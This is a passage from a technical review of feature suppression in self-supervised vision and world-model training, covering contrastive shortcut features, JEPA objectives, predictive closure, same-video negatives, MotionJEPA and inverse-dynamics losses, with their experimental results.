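The third dataset gives the most control over the competing feature. Chen and colleagues added channels to each image that encoded a random integer in binary, identical at every pixel. The augmentations altered only the colour channels, so both views of an image carried the same integer. On CIFAR-10, fewer than 15 bits were enough to make the encoder ignore the picture completely. Different contrastive losses, larger batches and a memory of past examples did not prevent this. Preliminary tests with BYOL, which uses no negatives, showed the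 same effect. A variational autoencoder, which is a reconstruction method, was far less affected.

Counting explains why so few bits suffice. Suppose the encoder records only the integer, which has $b$ bits, and the loss asks it to find the true partner among $N$ candidates. The partner always carries the right integer, and each of the $N-1$ negatives carries it by accident with probability $2^{-b}$. If $C$ negatives match by accident, the encoder can do no better than divide its guess equally among $1 + C$ candidates. Its loss is then

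$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log(1 + C)\right], \qquad C \sim \text{Binomial}(N-1,\ 2^{-b})$$

An encoder that records nothing has a loss of $\log N$. With 1,024 candidates the formula gives:

| Shared bits | Expected accidental matches | Remaining loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,023 | 6.93 |
| 5 | 32 | 3.48 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 0.57 |
| 15 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

Ten bits remove 92% of the loss and fifteen remove 99.7%. After fifteen bits, learning what the picture shows can lower the loss by at most 0.02, because it only helps to break rare ties. The picture could also have solved the whole task, but the bits are easier to learn. The calculation is idealised because it assumes that the network can push the scores of wrong candidates arbitrarily low.

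Larger batches help very slowly, because each additional shared bit halves the number of accidental matches, and the batch must double to restore it. Chen and colleagues estimate that 30 bits would require a batch of more than a billion examples, and conclude that contrastive learning depends on augmentations to remove easy features. For example, without random changes of colour, two crops of a photograph share its overall colouring, which competes with the object's class as a feature to learn.

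### Opposite encoders with the same loss

Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, proved that the InfoNCE loss can be equally low whether an encoder keeps a feature or loses it. In their definition, an encoder suppresses a feature if its outputs have the same distribution whatever value the feature takes. It distinguishes the feature if inputs with different values of that feature never receive the same output.

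They assume that the features are independent and that each is spread evenly over a sphere of the same dimension as the encoder's output. Then, for any feature, one encoder can suppress it and another can distinguish it, and with unlimited negatives both reach the lowest possible loss. An encoder can reach that loss by copying a single feature to its output, as with the noise in the moving-dot proof, but here the argument applies equally to nuisances and useful features.

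A second result is that if the true partner and all the negatives have the same value of some feature, every encoder that minimises the loss suppresses that feature. The feature can't help the encoder pick out the partner, so encoding it only makes the representations less evenly spread. The proposal to draw negatives from within a single trajectory, where the background is constant, relies on the same reasoning.

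Robinson and colleagues trained 33 SimCLR encoders on images that each had one of ten colours, one of ten shapes and one of ten textures. Encoders with a lower loss recognised colour better but shape and texture worse, so more thorough optimisation would not have fixed the problem. Harder negatives or a lower temperature made the encoders better at recognising shape and texture but worse at recognising colour.

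Their remedy, implicit feature modification, makes the task harder in the representation itself. If $s^+$ is the similarity between an input and its true partner, and $s_i^-$ its similarity to negative $i$, the modified loss is

$$\ell_\varepsilon = -\log \frac{e^{(s^+ - \varepsilon)/\tau}}{e^{(s^+ - \varepsilon)/\tau} + \sum_i e^{(s_i^- + \varepsilon)/\tau}}$$

Subtracting $\varepsilon$ from the partner's score and adding it to the others weakens the features that currently separate them, which pushes the model to learn additional ones. Robinson and colleagues average this loss with the ordinary one. On the coloured shapes, the combination improved all three features at each of three temperatures. The gains were smaller on ImageNet-100, where accuracy rose from 80.4% to 81.1%, and on medical images, where the share of variance explained in one measure of lung function rose from 0.566 to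 0.615.

Two more recent papers also study suppression. *Your contrastive learning problem is secretly a distribution alignment problem* (2025) restates the result as a property of the uniformity part of the loss and proposes a more flexible way of matching distributions. *Fisher Contrastive Learning to Mitigate Feature Suppression* (2026) defines a representation as suppressing features if it misses at least one member of a chosen family of target features. Its test case is the diagnosis of a form of leukaemia.

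*Discriminative Axis, Not Data Volume* (2026), a study of audio representations, criticises attempts to eliminate feature suppression by changing the loss or how negatives are sampled while keeping the dataset fixed. It emphasises instead which distinctions the training corpus forces a model to draw.

### A random cue that decides the reward

In video prediction, the second view is the future, so the two views share whatever persists or follows from the present. Training may therefore discard useful features that change at random. Pendharkar (2026), in *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features*, tested this with images of 12 by 12 pixels, in which a 3-by-3 patch in one corner shows one bit. Behind it, four wave patterns shift by a fixed amount at every step, so the moving background is perfectly predictable. In the main case, the bit is redrawn at random at each step,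 the agent cannot influence it, and an action earns a reward only if it matches the bit.

Pendharkar also tested bits that the agent controls and bits that have no bearing on the reward. Each objective used the same encoder architecture, with 128 outputs in the main experiments, and the JEPAs used a regulariser in the style of VICReg. The table gives the accuracy of a linear probe for the bit, averaged over three seeds, where guessing scores 0.50:

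| Objective | Controllable, relevant | Controllable, irrelevant | Uncontrollable, irrelevant | Uncontrollable, relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| JEPA | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| JEPA given the actions | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| JEPA with a controllability term | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| JEPA with reward labels | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 1.00 |
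| Supervised on the bit | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A sixth objective, inverse dynamics, scored 0.52 on the uncontrollable, relevant bit when the agent acted at random. It scored 1.00 when the agent's actions mostly matched the bit, but those actions are effectively labels for it. The estimated mutual information between the bit and the plain JEPA's representation was zero, out of a maximum of 0.69 nats (one bit of information).

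The representation's variation was spread over roughly 40 directions, so it had not collapsed. Increasing the number of outputs from 16 to 1,024 raised the JEPA's accuracy only from 0.51 to 0.56. By contrast, the reward-trained version recovered the bit perfectly with reward labels on just 5% of the steps.

Pendharkar then varied how often the bit kept its value, in a second environment with larger images. The bit always determined the reward. A JEPA recovered it perfectly when it never changed, but averaged only 0.61 when it changed at random. So how well the JEPA kept the bit depended on how predictable it was, regardless of its importance for the reward.

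Unpredictability doesn't explain every result in the table, though. The next value of a controllable bit follows from its current value and the action, so a JEPA that receives the actions could predict it without error. Yet the JEPA lost that bit as completely as the random one. This contradicts the claim in Pendharkar's introduction that controllable, relevant features are a trivial case that every objective keeps. The most likely explanation is that functions of the moving waves, which are equally predictable, filled the representation, as functions of the stationary dot's position may have done in the three-dot test.

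All of these environments are small and synthetic. Pendharkar claims only that the failure exists, not that it is common in natural data or occurs in any large pretrained model.

### Choosing features as a set

Levy and colleagues reply that Pendharkar's cue predicts nothing except the reward, which a plain JEPA never receives. By contrast, a real traffic light's current colour indicates whether a waiting cyclist is about to ride off, even though its next colour may be hard to predict. An encoder that keeps the cyclist can therefore predict the cyclist's movement better if it also keeps the light.

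They call their account predictive closure. A feature is any function of an observation, and $Y_t(S)$ stands for the values that a set of features $S$ takes at time $t$. The entropy $H$ of these values is the average number of bits needed to specify them. A regulariser such as SIGReg, if it fully succeeds, gives every encoder's output the same distribution $P$. All encoders then store the same amount of information, $H(P)$, and Levy and colleagues call a set feasible if some encoder can represent it and its entropy is exactly that amount. They prove that ideal training selects

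$$S^* \in \arg\max_{S\ \text{feasible}} I\big(Y_t(S);\, Y_{t+1}(S)\big)$$

In words, the encoder keeps the feasible set of features that carries the most information about its own future.

The proof connects the squared prediction error to information. Let $Z_t$ be the representation, with $k$ dimensions, and suppose that the best predictor's errors follow a bell curve with variance $\sigma_f$ in every dimension. The expected squared error is then $k\sigma_f$, and the information that one representation carries about the next is

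$$I(Z_t; Z_{t+1}) = H(P) - \frac{k}{2}\log(2\pi e\,\sigma_f) - c$$

where $c$ is a correction for rounding to finite precision. Only $\sigma_f$ differs between encoders, so the encoder with the smallest error is also the one with the most information about its next output. The representation and the features recoverable from it determine each other, so the statement carries over to sets of features. If the errors don't follow a bell curve, training maximises only a lower bound on this information.

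Writing $X_t$ for the whole current observation, Levy and colleagues split the shortfall from the maximum into two parts. The selected set minimises

$$\underbrace{H(Y_{t+1}\mid X_t)}_{\text{aleatoric uncertainty}} + \underbrace{I(X_t; Y_{t+1}\mid Y_t)}_{\text{predictive leakage}}$$

Aleatoric uncertainty is the randomness that remains in the set's next values even given everything in the current frame. Predictive leakage is the information in the current frame that would help predict those values but that the set leaves out. Keeping a light that changes at random increases aleatoric uncertainty, because its next colour can't be known, but dropping it increases predictive leakage, because the cyclist becomes harder to predict. The light stays if the leakage it removes outweighs its own randomness and the room it takes up.

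The formula also limits how much this can help useful features. Any set of features that includes a random light is at least as uncertain as the light itself, whereas a fixed background has no uncertainty and leaks nothing. If the background has enough detail to fill the representation by itself, the representation will keep the background, no matter how many cyclists obey the light. Levy and colleagues explain the failure of JEPAs on fixed backgrounds and the Enigma Team's fixed pattern this way. A city street has far more static detail than a typical representation can hold, so links between features may matter mainly where augmentation or some other measure has already made the model less likely to keep static detail.

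### Three tests of selection

Levy and colleagues tested the account on sequences of collages made from CIFAR-10 photographs. The representation had only three dimensions, which forced features to compete. They trained with the prediction loss and SIGReg, ran three seeds per setting, and probed the frozen encoder on unseen photographs.

The first experiment is a small version of the traffic light example. Each collage contains two photographs and a small light, which turns red or green at random with equal probability at each step. At every step, a new photograph also replaces one of the two. With probability $q$ the light determines which one is replaced, and otherwise the choice is random. Since $q$ doesn't affect the light's colour, it changes only how much the light helps to predict the photographs.

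In their formulas, the light points to the right position with probability $(1+q)/2$. If the representation identifies both photographs, the light therefore adds $1 - h\big((1+q)/2\big)$ bits about the next frame, where $h$ is the entropy of a biased coin. The gain is 0.19 bits at $q = 0.5$, 0.46 bits at $q = 0.75$ and a full bit at $q = 1$, while storing the light takes one bit whatever the value of $q$. As predicted, at all three regulariser strengths tested, the light became easier to decode as $q$ rose, though stronger regularisation weakened the effect.

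In the second experiment, each collage held four photographs, in positions A, B, C and D. Photographs could jump between A and B, or between C and D, but never from one pair to the other. Levy and colleagues changed only the probability that C's photograph jumps to D, raising it from 0.60 to 1. In all three runs, the better-represented pair switched from A and B to C and D.

This result is hard to explain if each position is scored separately, because the photograph in one position doesn't predict which photograph will occupy that position next. But a preference for slow features can explain it if the features may combine positions. The following arithmetic is not in the paper. The summed brightness of a pair's photographs stays the same when they trade places, and its correlation from one frame to the next equals the pair's average jumping probability. For A and B this is $(1 + 0.6)/2 =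 0.80$. For C and D it is $(0.9 + p)/2$, where $p$ is the probability that Levy and colleagues varied, so C and D become the slower pair once $p$ exceeds 0.70. The probes can't rule this out, because a representation that recorded which photographs a pair contains but not where they are would also pass them.

A similar combination exists for the traffic light. At $q = 1$, the first photograph's brightness, measured from the average, can be multiplied by 1.41 when the light shows that the photograph will stay and by 0.59 when it will go. The result correlates at 0.60 between frames, whereas no function of the photographs alone exceeds 0.50. Encoding the light can therefore also help an algorithm that selects only for slow outputs.

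The third experiment separates the accounts better. Levy and colleagues reused A and B, with an average jumping probability of 0.85, and compared them with a cycle of 2, 4, 8 or 16 photographs with an average of 0.93. The summed brightness of the cycle correlates at 0.93 whatever its length, so a preference for slow combinations gives no reason to expect A and B to be kept over the cycle. Predictive closure does, because a cycle of sixteen photographs doesn't fit into three dimensions, and no part of it can be fully predicted without the photographs left out.

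Decoding accuracy for the cycle fell with every increase in its length. At sixteen photographs, A and B were better represented than the cycle in all three runs at the main setting, but this reversal occurred in only one of three runs at the weakest regulariser strength. As the number of photographs grew, they also shrank from 90 pixels wide to 32 to keep their total area constant, and their layout changed. Part of the decline may therefore reflect how hard small pictures are to read. This experiment best distinguishes predictive closure from a preference for slow combinations, but it also has the most alternative explanations.

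### Steering one feature through another

If features survive as sets, one way to keep a feature is to target another that is linked to it. Levy and colleagues tried this in two ways, both with the four-photograph collages.

One intervention added a loss for reconstructing a coarse, 4-by-4-pixel version of the photograph in C. At the largest weight on this loss, probes decoded D almost as accurately as C, although the loss did not include D, and A and B became less well represented. The changes were not uniform across weights, and each setting had only one training run. C and D already had the advantage at high values of $p$, so the settings where A and B would otherwise have been better represented are more informative.

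The other intervention gave the photograph in C directly to the predictor through a separate encoder, so the main encoder no longer had to store C to predict D. In Levy and colleagues' derivation, extra input $U_t$ subtracts $I(U_t; Y_{t+1} \mid Y_t)$ from the sum to be minimised, which is the information the input adds about the set's next values beyond its current ones. Sets that contain features predictable from C should benefit most.

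D was indeed better represented when C's photograph jumped to D with probability 0.75 or more, and worse at 0.60. But A improved at every setting, while B mostly declined. Predictive closure assigns value to A and B only as a pair, and Levy and colleagues acknowledge that predictive closure does not explain this split. The separate encoder also increased the network's total capacity.

A robot's action is extra input of the same kind. Levy and colleagues therefore suggest that a JEPA given actions should favour features the agent can affect, though they note that this has yet to be tested with real actions. Pendharkar's table offers a partial test, in which the JEPA with actions lost the controllable bit. This doesn't contradict the theory, because the moving background was just as predictable as the bit, and the theory doesn't determine which of two equally predictable features is kept.

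### When ranking features one by one is enough

Predictive closure and the slow-feature account agree when features evolve independently. Each feature then contributes a fixed amount of information, whatever else the encoder keeps:

$$I\big(Y_t(S); Y_{t+1}(S)\big) = \sum_{i \in S} I\big(\phi_i(X_t);\, \phi_i(X_{t+1})\big)$$

If all features $\phi_i$ use the same amount of capacity, the best set consists of the features that best predict their own values across frames. A Gaussian feature with correlation $\rho$ between frames contributes $-\tfrac12\log(1-\rho^2)$, which grows as the feature slows down. If features use different amounts of capacity, the best set is the one with the highest total value that fits within the limit, but each feature's value and capacity use still don't depend on which other features are chosen.

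Linked features have no such fixed list of values. The traffic light is worth nothing to an encoder that does not represent traffic, but may be worth keeping for one that tracks the cyclist. A feature can also disappear without any change in its own behaviour. Levy and colleagues give the example of adding sensors for an unrelated but highly predictable process, which could push features of the original observations out of the representation. Judging whether a nuisance could displace a useful feature therefore requires knowing how slowly each changes, what else is in the data, how much of it fits in the representation, and what the useful feature helps to predict.

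## Whether the bias can be trained away

If a robotics model encodes the wallpaper but not the robot's arm, the team could suspect three causes. If the representation is too small, a wider one should capture the arm. If the team chose poor settings, a search over settings should fix the problem. If the training objective is at fault, neither remedy will help until the team changes the objective.

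Limited width is the weakest of these explanations. Pendharkar widened a representation from 16 numbers to 1,024 and barely improved the accuracy on his random cue, and functions of a slow nuisance signal can fill the spare dimensions. It is harder to tell whether the objective or the settings cause the bias. The practicality of any remedy also depends on whether the developer has to know beforehand which features matter.

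### Negatives from the same video

In *Contrast encodes inductive bias*, Gulati and Nemenman trace the problem to the choice of negatives in contrastive losses. They tested this on the moving dot from 2022, with its SimCLR-style predictor unchanged, and on real footage of a swinging pendulum, with 1,000 training videos of 60 frames each. For the pendulum they used DySIB (Dynamical Symmetric Information Bottleneck), which encodes two consecutive frames as a bell-curve distribution over a few numbers and predicts the encoding of the next two frames. Both methods train with InfoNCE.

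The 2022 experiments compared only two extremes, a background that never changes during a video and one that changes completely with every frame. Gulati and Nemenman filled in the range between them. Each pixel receives its own noise $\eta_t$, which follows

$$\eta_t = \mu + \alpha(\eta_{t-1} - \mu) + \sqrt{1-\alpha^2}\,(\xi_t - \mu)$$

where $\xi_t$ is fresh noise with mean $\mu$, and $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 1. A separate factor $\sigma$ sets how strongly the noise covers the picture. With $\alpha = 0$ the noise is new in every frame, and with $\alpha = 1$ it stays fixed. In between, it has a correlation time

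$$\tau = -\frac{1}{\ln \alpha}$$

which is the number of frames after which the correlation has dropped to about 37%. For example, $\alpha = 0.94$ gives a correlation time of about 16 frames.

Both methods normally compare the true next encoding with negatives, which are encodings of the same moment in other videos. With these negatives, the probe error in both systems rose as fixed noise grew stronger, until the probes did little better than guessing. With changing noise, the error stayed close to that of a supervised network.

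Gulati and Nemenman then took the negatives from other moments of the same video and changed nothing else in the loss. With fixed noise, the probe errors now followed the supervised ones too, at every noise strength they tried. For the pendulum, even the supervised network does worse with fixed noise, because the noise hides the same parts of the picture in both input frames.

In a version of DySIB with only two outputs, the encodings of all the pendulum videos form a ring when there is no noise, and the position on the ring gives the pendulum's angle. Fixed noise and ordinary negatives break the ring into clusters, one for each video. Within a cluster, the encodings still trace an arc as the pendulum swings, but the arcs of different videos don't line up. The encoder still records the angle, but in a different way for each video, so a single probe can't read it. Using negatives from the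 same video restores the ring.

### Why the shortcut disappears

The algebra is simple if the similarity between a forecast and a candidate is a dot product, because features then contribute to it by addition. Let $m_j$ be the part of candidate $j$'s score that comes from the motion and $c$ the part that comes from the fixed noise. Within one video, $c$ is the same for the true partner and for every negative, so it cancels:

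$$\frac{e^{m_+ + c}}{\sum_j e^{m_j + c}} = \frac{e^{m_+}}{\sum_j e^{m_j}}$$

Encoding the noise therefore can't lower the loss, as it can when the negatives come from other videos.

The two choices of negatives also correspond to two different quantities. InfoNCE maximises a lower bound on the mutual information between the encoding $Z_t$ and its forecast $\hat Z_t$. As Gulati and Nemenman point out, the choice of negatives determines what that information is conditional on:

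$$\text{other videos, same moment: } I(Z_t; \hat Z_t \mid t) \qquad \text{same video, other moments: } I(Z_t; \hat Z_t \mid \text{video})$$

A fixed background has only one possible value within a given video, so it adds zero bits to the second quantity, but it can add a lot to the first. Neither quantity is the unconditional information between the encoding and the forecast. Estimating that would require negatives from all videos and all moments, with suitable weights.

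The formulas also imply a shortcut that neither system contains. Using negatives from the same video would encourage an encoder to represent any signal that changes in the same way during every recording, such as a clock in the corner of the picture or a lengthening shadow. Because such a signal has the same value in all videos at a given moment, it helps distinguish the frames of one video but not one video from another.

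Noise that drifts during a video has a similar effect, which explains the one remaining failure. On the 17-frame dot videos, the error was low for very short and very long correlation times $\tau$ and peaked when $\tau$ was close to the length of the video. If $\tau$ is 1 frame, the noise has almost no correlation with its value three frames earlier, so it can't help a forecast. If $\tau$ is 1,700 frames, the noise in the first and last frames has a correlation of 0.99, so it hardly distinguishes them. At $\tau = 17$ that correlation is 0.39, so the noise is still partly predictable but differs enough between frames to identify the right frame.

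Gulati and Nemenman compare this to a classical result on filters, in which a signal and noise differ only in timing. A method that relies on timing can't tell them apart when both change at the same rate. The peak was small for moderate noise. At a high noise strength it was pronounced, but it shrank as the videos got longer, and the excess over the supervised error fell roughly as a power of their length. Longer videos did not help the model with ordinary negatives.

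### What the choice of negatives assumes

These results are strong evidence that poor tuning is not the cause. For each combination of noise strength, correlation time and length, Gulati and Nemenman trained 50 dot models with random settings and reported the one whose probe located the dot best. With ordinary negatives and strong fixed noise, even the best of the 50 performed close to chance.

The same procedure shows the remedy at its best, because a user without labels for the dot's position can't select a model by its probe error. The researchers also show results for the five best settings, so the success doesn't depend on one lucky run. They studied only losses with explicit negatives, and they raise the open question of whether a similar change would help VICReg or SIGReg, which have none.

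Their remedy also requires each video to cover a wide range of the system's possible states, since a video of a motionless pendulum has no different states to compare. If a video lasts longer than one full swing, the loss pushes apart frames that show the same state, so they advise limiting periodic recordings to one period.

Negatives from the same video remove the reward for encoding anything static, including static features that matter. The layout of a maze or a car parked across the road stays the same throughout a recording, so the loss treats it the same as dust on the lens. This remedy doesn't need a list of useful features, but it does assume that they change within a video. Gulati and Nemenman suggest mixing negatives from the same video with negatives from other videos on a schedule, which the user would have to base on what they know about the nuisances.

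### A loss built on difference images

In *MotionJEPA*, Karmann, Li and colleagues try to keep both the static and the moving parts of a scene, without using negatives or action labels. Their method subtracts each frame $o_t$ from the next one and encodes the difference. A patch of wallpaper that looks the same in both frames becomes zero in this difference image, while a ball that has moved leaves marks at its old and new positions.

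A second encoder $D$ turns the difference image into a vector $d_t$, and a small network $P$ has to predict that vector from the ordinary representations of the two frames:

$$d_t = D(o_{t+1} - o_t), \qquad \hat d_t = P(z_t, z_{t+1})$$

The full loss, with the weights that Karmann and colleagues use throughout, is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{MSE}(\hat z_{t+1}, z_{t+1}) + 0.5\,\mathrm{MSE}(\hat d_t, d_t) + 2\,\mathrm{SIGReg}(d) + 0.25\,\mathrm{SIGReg}(z)$$

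where MSE is the mean squared error. The first term is the usual forecast of the next representation. Without the third term, $D$ could output a constant, and $P$ could predict it without any information. SIGReg forces the output of $D$ to vary, and the only material it can vary with is what changed in the picture. $P$ can match it only if the two representations contain those changes. The last term keeps the incentive for static features that an ordinary JEPA already has. After training, the user discards $D$ and $P$.

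### Three games with known contents

Karmann and colleagues wrote three simple games to see which features learned representations keep. In Pong, the agent moves both bats, and the screen also shows a ball and a score. In Dino, a dinosaur jumps over a cactus under drifting clouds. A row of hearts shows its lives, and the sky's colour can vary. In Golf, the player moves a ball across a wooden surface, past sliding bars and a rotating cross.

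Six to eight numbers describe everything in a game except velocities, and the representation uses 192 numbers. All the models use the same image encoder and train on 10 million four-frame episodes with random actions and starting positions. Karmann and colleagues used a large nonlinear probe to test whether a feature was present at all, however awkwardly the network had encoded it.

The table gives the probes' errors, averaged over three runs. An error of 0 is perfect, and an error of 1 is no better than guessing the average. "SIGReg" here means LeWorldModel, which combines SIGReg with a prediction of the next representation. The usual version tests one moment across many videos, while the pooled version tests all frames from all videos together. "Tuned" means the researchers chose the weight on the regulariser, or on the inverse-dynamics loss, separately for each game.

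| Method | Pong: ball | Pong: bats | Pong: score | Dino: average | Golf: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained encoder | 0.143 | 0.093 | 0.115 | 0.361 | 0.776 |
| SIGReg | 0.999 | 1.002 | 0.003 | 0.394 | 0.763 |
| SIGReg, tuned | 0.163 | 0.018 | 0.012 | 0.282 | 0.760 |
| Pooled SIGReg | 0.890 | 0.014 | 0.005 | 0.331 | 0.694 |
| Pooled SIGReg, tuned | 0.012 | 0.004 | 0.008 | 0.301 | 0.299 |
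| Inverse dynamics | 1.001 | 0.002 | 1.002 | 0.649 | 0.727 |
| Inverse dynamics, tuned | 0.983 | 0.002 | 1.003 | 0.606 | 0.727 |
| *MotionJEPA* | 0.005 | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.021 | 0.061 |

Representations trained with SIGReg at its default weight encoded the score but nothing that moves. Those trained with inverse dynamics encoded the bats, which the agent controls, but did not encode the ball or the score. *MotionJEPA* encoded all three and was the only method with an error below 0.1 for every feature of every game.

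The untrained encoder provides the strongest evidence in the dispute about causes. A probe could locate the ball quite well from a network with random weights, so training with SIGReg removed information that had been available. In Dino, the probe error for the dinosaur fell to about 0.1, then rose back to 1 between 5,000 and 20,000 training steps. A network that was too small or trained too briefly would not learn a feature and then lose it. The training loss did not reflect the change, so a developer who watched only the loss would have missed it.

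*MotionJEPA*'s advantage is smaller in forecasts than in the encodings of real frames. When its predictor forecast five steps ahead, the error was 0.12 for the ball in Pong, 0.24 for the cactus in Dino and 0.35 for the cross in Golf. Averaged over all the features of a game, its forecasts still had the lowest error in all three games. Planning depends on such forecasts, so a planner needs accurate predictions as well as an encoder that keeps the relevant features.

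### How much tuning repairs

Karmann and colleagues conclude that the other methods fail because of "a fundamental limitation of JEPA anti-collapse mechanisms" rather than their settings. Their table only partly supports this. On Pong, tuning alone cut the average error of the usual SIGReg from 0.658 to 0.061. The pooled version, once tuned, reached 0.008, compared with 0.004 for *MotionJEPA*, so an existing regulariser with the right weight almost completely fixes the problem on that game.

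A stronger weight on SIGReg plausibly helps because smooth functions of one slow variable can't together form the Gaussian distribution that SIGReg pushes the embeddings toward. The larger the penalty for departing from that distribution, the more the encoder can reduce the loss by using other variables, such as the position of the ball.

Tuning did not fully remove the bias on Dino and Golf. On Dino, the tuned, pooled version still had errors of 0.65 for the cactus and 0.50 for the clouds. A third version of SIGReg, which runs its test along the time axis, kept the cactus and the dinosaur almost perfectly when tuned, but lost the clouds, the hearts and the sky, which the usual version kept. Each Dino feature was therefore kept by at least one SIGReg model, but no single model kept them all. On Golf, tuning more than halved the pooled version's average error, but it kept only the cross well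 and had errors above 0.3 for the ball, the bars and the wood.

The search was also narrow. It varied one weight per method, over ten values from 0.1 to 100. For the usual SIGReg, the best values were at the ends of that range, 100 on Pong and 0.1 on Golf, so better values may lie outside it. Karmann and colleagues didn't vary the width of the representation or the time between frames. The time between frames matters here because Klindt and colleagues recovered a lost joint of their simulated arm just by comparing frames further apart.

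The best weights for SIGReg differ by a factor of 1,000 between Pong and Golf, and Karmann and colleagues searched for them using probes that require the true state of each game. *MotionJEPA* used one set of weights for all three games. A developer with unlabelled video can't run such a search, so a method that needs it would fail in practice even if good settings exist.

*H-JEPA*'s DROID runs without inverse dynamics support the same conclusion. They used the pooled form of SIGReg, and increasing its weight only delayed the collapse. This suggests that the pooled form may have worked on Pong because the game is simple. But DROID differs from Pong in many ways, and these runs can't isolate which difference explains the result.

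### Planning in front of a wooden background

Probes show whether a feature is present, but not whether a planner can use it. To test this, Karmann and colleagues replaced the plain backgrounds in four simulated control tasks with a photograph of wood. Each episode shows a different crop of the photograph, which stays fixed throughout the episode. In Cube, a gripper moves a cube; in Push-T, an agent pushes a T-shaped block; in Reacher, a two-jointed arm moves to a target; and in Two-Room, an agent finds its way through a door.

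The planner imagines the results of 300 candidate sequences of actions and prefers those whose predicted final representation lies closest to that of a goal image. It refines the best of them over several rounds. The table gives the percentage of successful episodes for goals 25 steps away, with the average for goals 50 steps away in the last column:

| Method | Cube | Push-T | Reacher | Two-Room | Average | Average, 50 steps |
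|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIGReg | 43.6 | 4.0 | 5.2 | 28.8 | 20.4 | 11.8 |
| Pooled SIGReg | 55.2 | 14.4 | 49.2 | 48.0 | 41.7 | 31.9 |
| Inverse dynamics | 76.0 | 83.6 | 49.2 | 100.0 | 77.2 | 59.3 |
| *MotionJEPA* without SIGReg on $z$ | 60.4 | 76.8 | 24.8 | 99.6 | 65.4 | 49.2 |
| *MotionJEPA* | 78.0 | 78.4 | 71.2 | 99.6 | 81.8 | 70.3 |
| *MotionJEPA* with inverse dynamics | 80.8 | 82.4 | 82.4 | 100.0 | 86.4 | 71.6 |

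The damage to the SIGReg model is severe. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-JEPA*, ran the same model on these tasks with plain backgrounds, and it succeeded in 84.5% of Push-T episodes and 79.9% of Reacher episodes. But they trained it for 50 epochs, while Karmann and colleagues trained it for only 10, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the wood.

The wood harms planning by leaving little of the representation for the arm or the block, which is displacement rather than reliance in the terms used at the start. It doesn't affect the planner directly because it looks the same in the current and goal images, so its contribution to the distance between them cancels, as *H-JEPA* notes for robot video.

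The SIGReg models were not tuned for this comparison. The usual version kept its published weight of 0.09, and the pooled version used the weight of 1 found in the search on the games. The gap between them and *MotionJEPA* is therefore an upper estimate of what the new loss adds.

In Reacher, the target never moves during an episode, so a remedy that simply favoured motion would have lost it. With the nonlinear probe, the error in the target's position was 0.046 for *MotionJEPA* and 0.052 for SIGReg, but 0.125 for inverse dynamics. With linear probes, the error stayed at about 0.125 for every method. *MotionJEPA* presumably kept the target because of the SIGReg term on the ordinary representation. Removing that term also hurt planning in every task except Two-Room.

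The method probably also learns to represent unpredictable changes, such as rain or the flicker of a screen. Neither test would reveal this weakness, because all of these distractors stand still and the three games are deterministic. Rain and flicker appear in the difference image just as a moving ball does. The network $P$ receives both frames, so it can account for the flicker perfectly if the representations contain it, and the difference loss rewards them for containing it. Only the forecasting term counteracts this. *H-JEPA*'s reward for change between frames had a similar weakness on DROID. A moving camera would be even harder to handle, because it would make the wallpaper appear in every difference image.

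### What the actions reveal

Inverse dynamics uses information that the pictures don't contain. An encoder that has to reveal which action occurred between two frames must keep whatever the action changed. Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf (2026), in *Sensorimotor World Models*, rely on this alone to prevent collapse. Their loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{MSE}(\hat z_{t+1}, z_{t+1}) + \lambda\,\mathrm{MSE}(\hat a_t, a_t)$$

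where the model predicts the action $\hat a_t$ from $z_t$ and $z_{t+1}$. A collapsed encoder leaves the model no better guess than the average action, and any improvement on that requires some information about what the action did.

In their experiments with dots, the representation had 64 dimensions, but nearly all of its variance lay in as many directions as the agent could control. There were four such directions with two independently controlled dots, and two when the dots always moved together. When they added a dot that moved at random, the encoder left it out, since recording it would have raised the forecasting error without helping to identify the action.

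In another experiment, the agent moved a triangle that also rotated at random. When Ivashkov and colleagues decoded the representation into an image, they got a round blur, an average over all the orientations. Once the agent could control the rotation too, the decoded triangle was sharp.

When planning with plain backgrounds, this model roughly matched SIGReg on Push-T, Reacher and Two-Room. On Cube it succeeded in 84% of episodes, against 59% for SIGReg. But probes recovered less information from its representations about things that the agent influences only indirectly. In Push-T, a linear probe explained 66% of the variance in the block's orientation, compared with 93% for SIGReg.

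Ivashkov and colleagues acknowledge that their method may discard information that a later task needs, and consider this "a feature rather than a bug". Such a loss is a fault in *MotionJEPA*'s Golf game, where inverse dynamics kept the player's ball but lost the bars and the cross, even though hitting one of them ends the game. Inverse dynamics could likewise lose a cyclist in front of a self-driving car, because the driver has no control over the cyclist.

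The method can also retain features that the agent doesn't control. If the recordings come from a driver who brakes whenever a light turns red, the light helps to identify the action, so the encoder may keep it. That is useful in this case, but Ivashkov and colleagues warn that the same kind of correlation could bring in distractors.

*Delta-JEPA* recovers the action from only the difference $z_{t+1} - z_t$, where other methods give the decoder both vectors. Zhang and colleagues worry that a decoder given both could infer the action from clues in a single state, so that training it would do little to make the encoder represent the change between states. Their decoder also has to recover five successive actions from the difference between two representations five steps apart. On Cube, their model succeeded in 79.3% of episodes, against 64.1% for the SIGReg model, and it had the highest average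 in the other three tasks as well. These tasks had plain backgrounds, so the results measure planning in general and are weak evidence about suppression.

The inverse-dynamics results in the wooden-background table are a better test, because Karmann and colleagues used the difference form there. The method did very well on Push-T and Two-Room, but on Reacher it succeeded in only 49.2% of episodes. The nonlinear probe's errors on the arm's two joint angles were 1.16 and 0.82 radians, compared with 0.01 and 0.03 for *MotionJEPA*. The agent controls those joints, so having the actions doesn't guarantee that the encoder keeps everything they affect. One of the conditions Ivashkov and colleagues name is that two consecutive frames must reveal the action, which may not hold in such cases.

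### Inverse dynamics on real robot video

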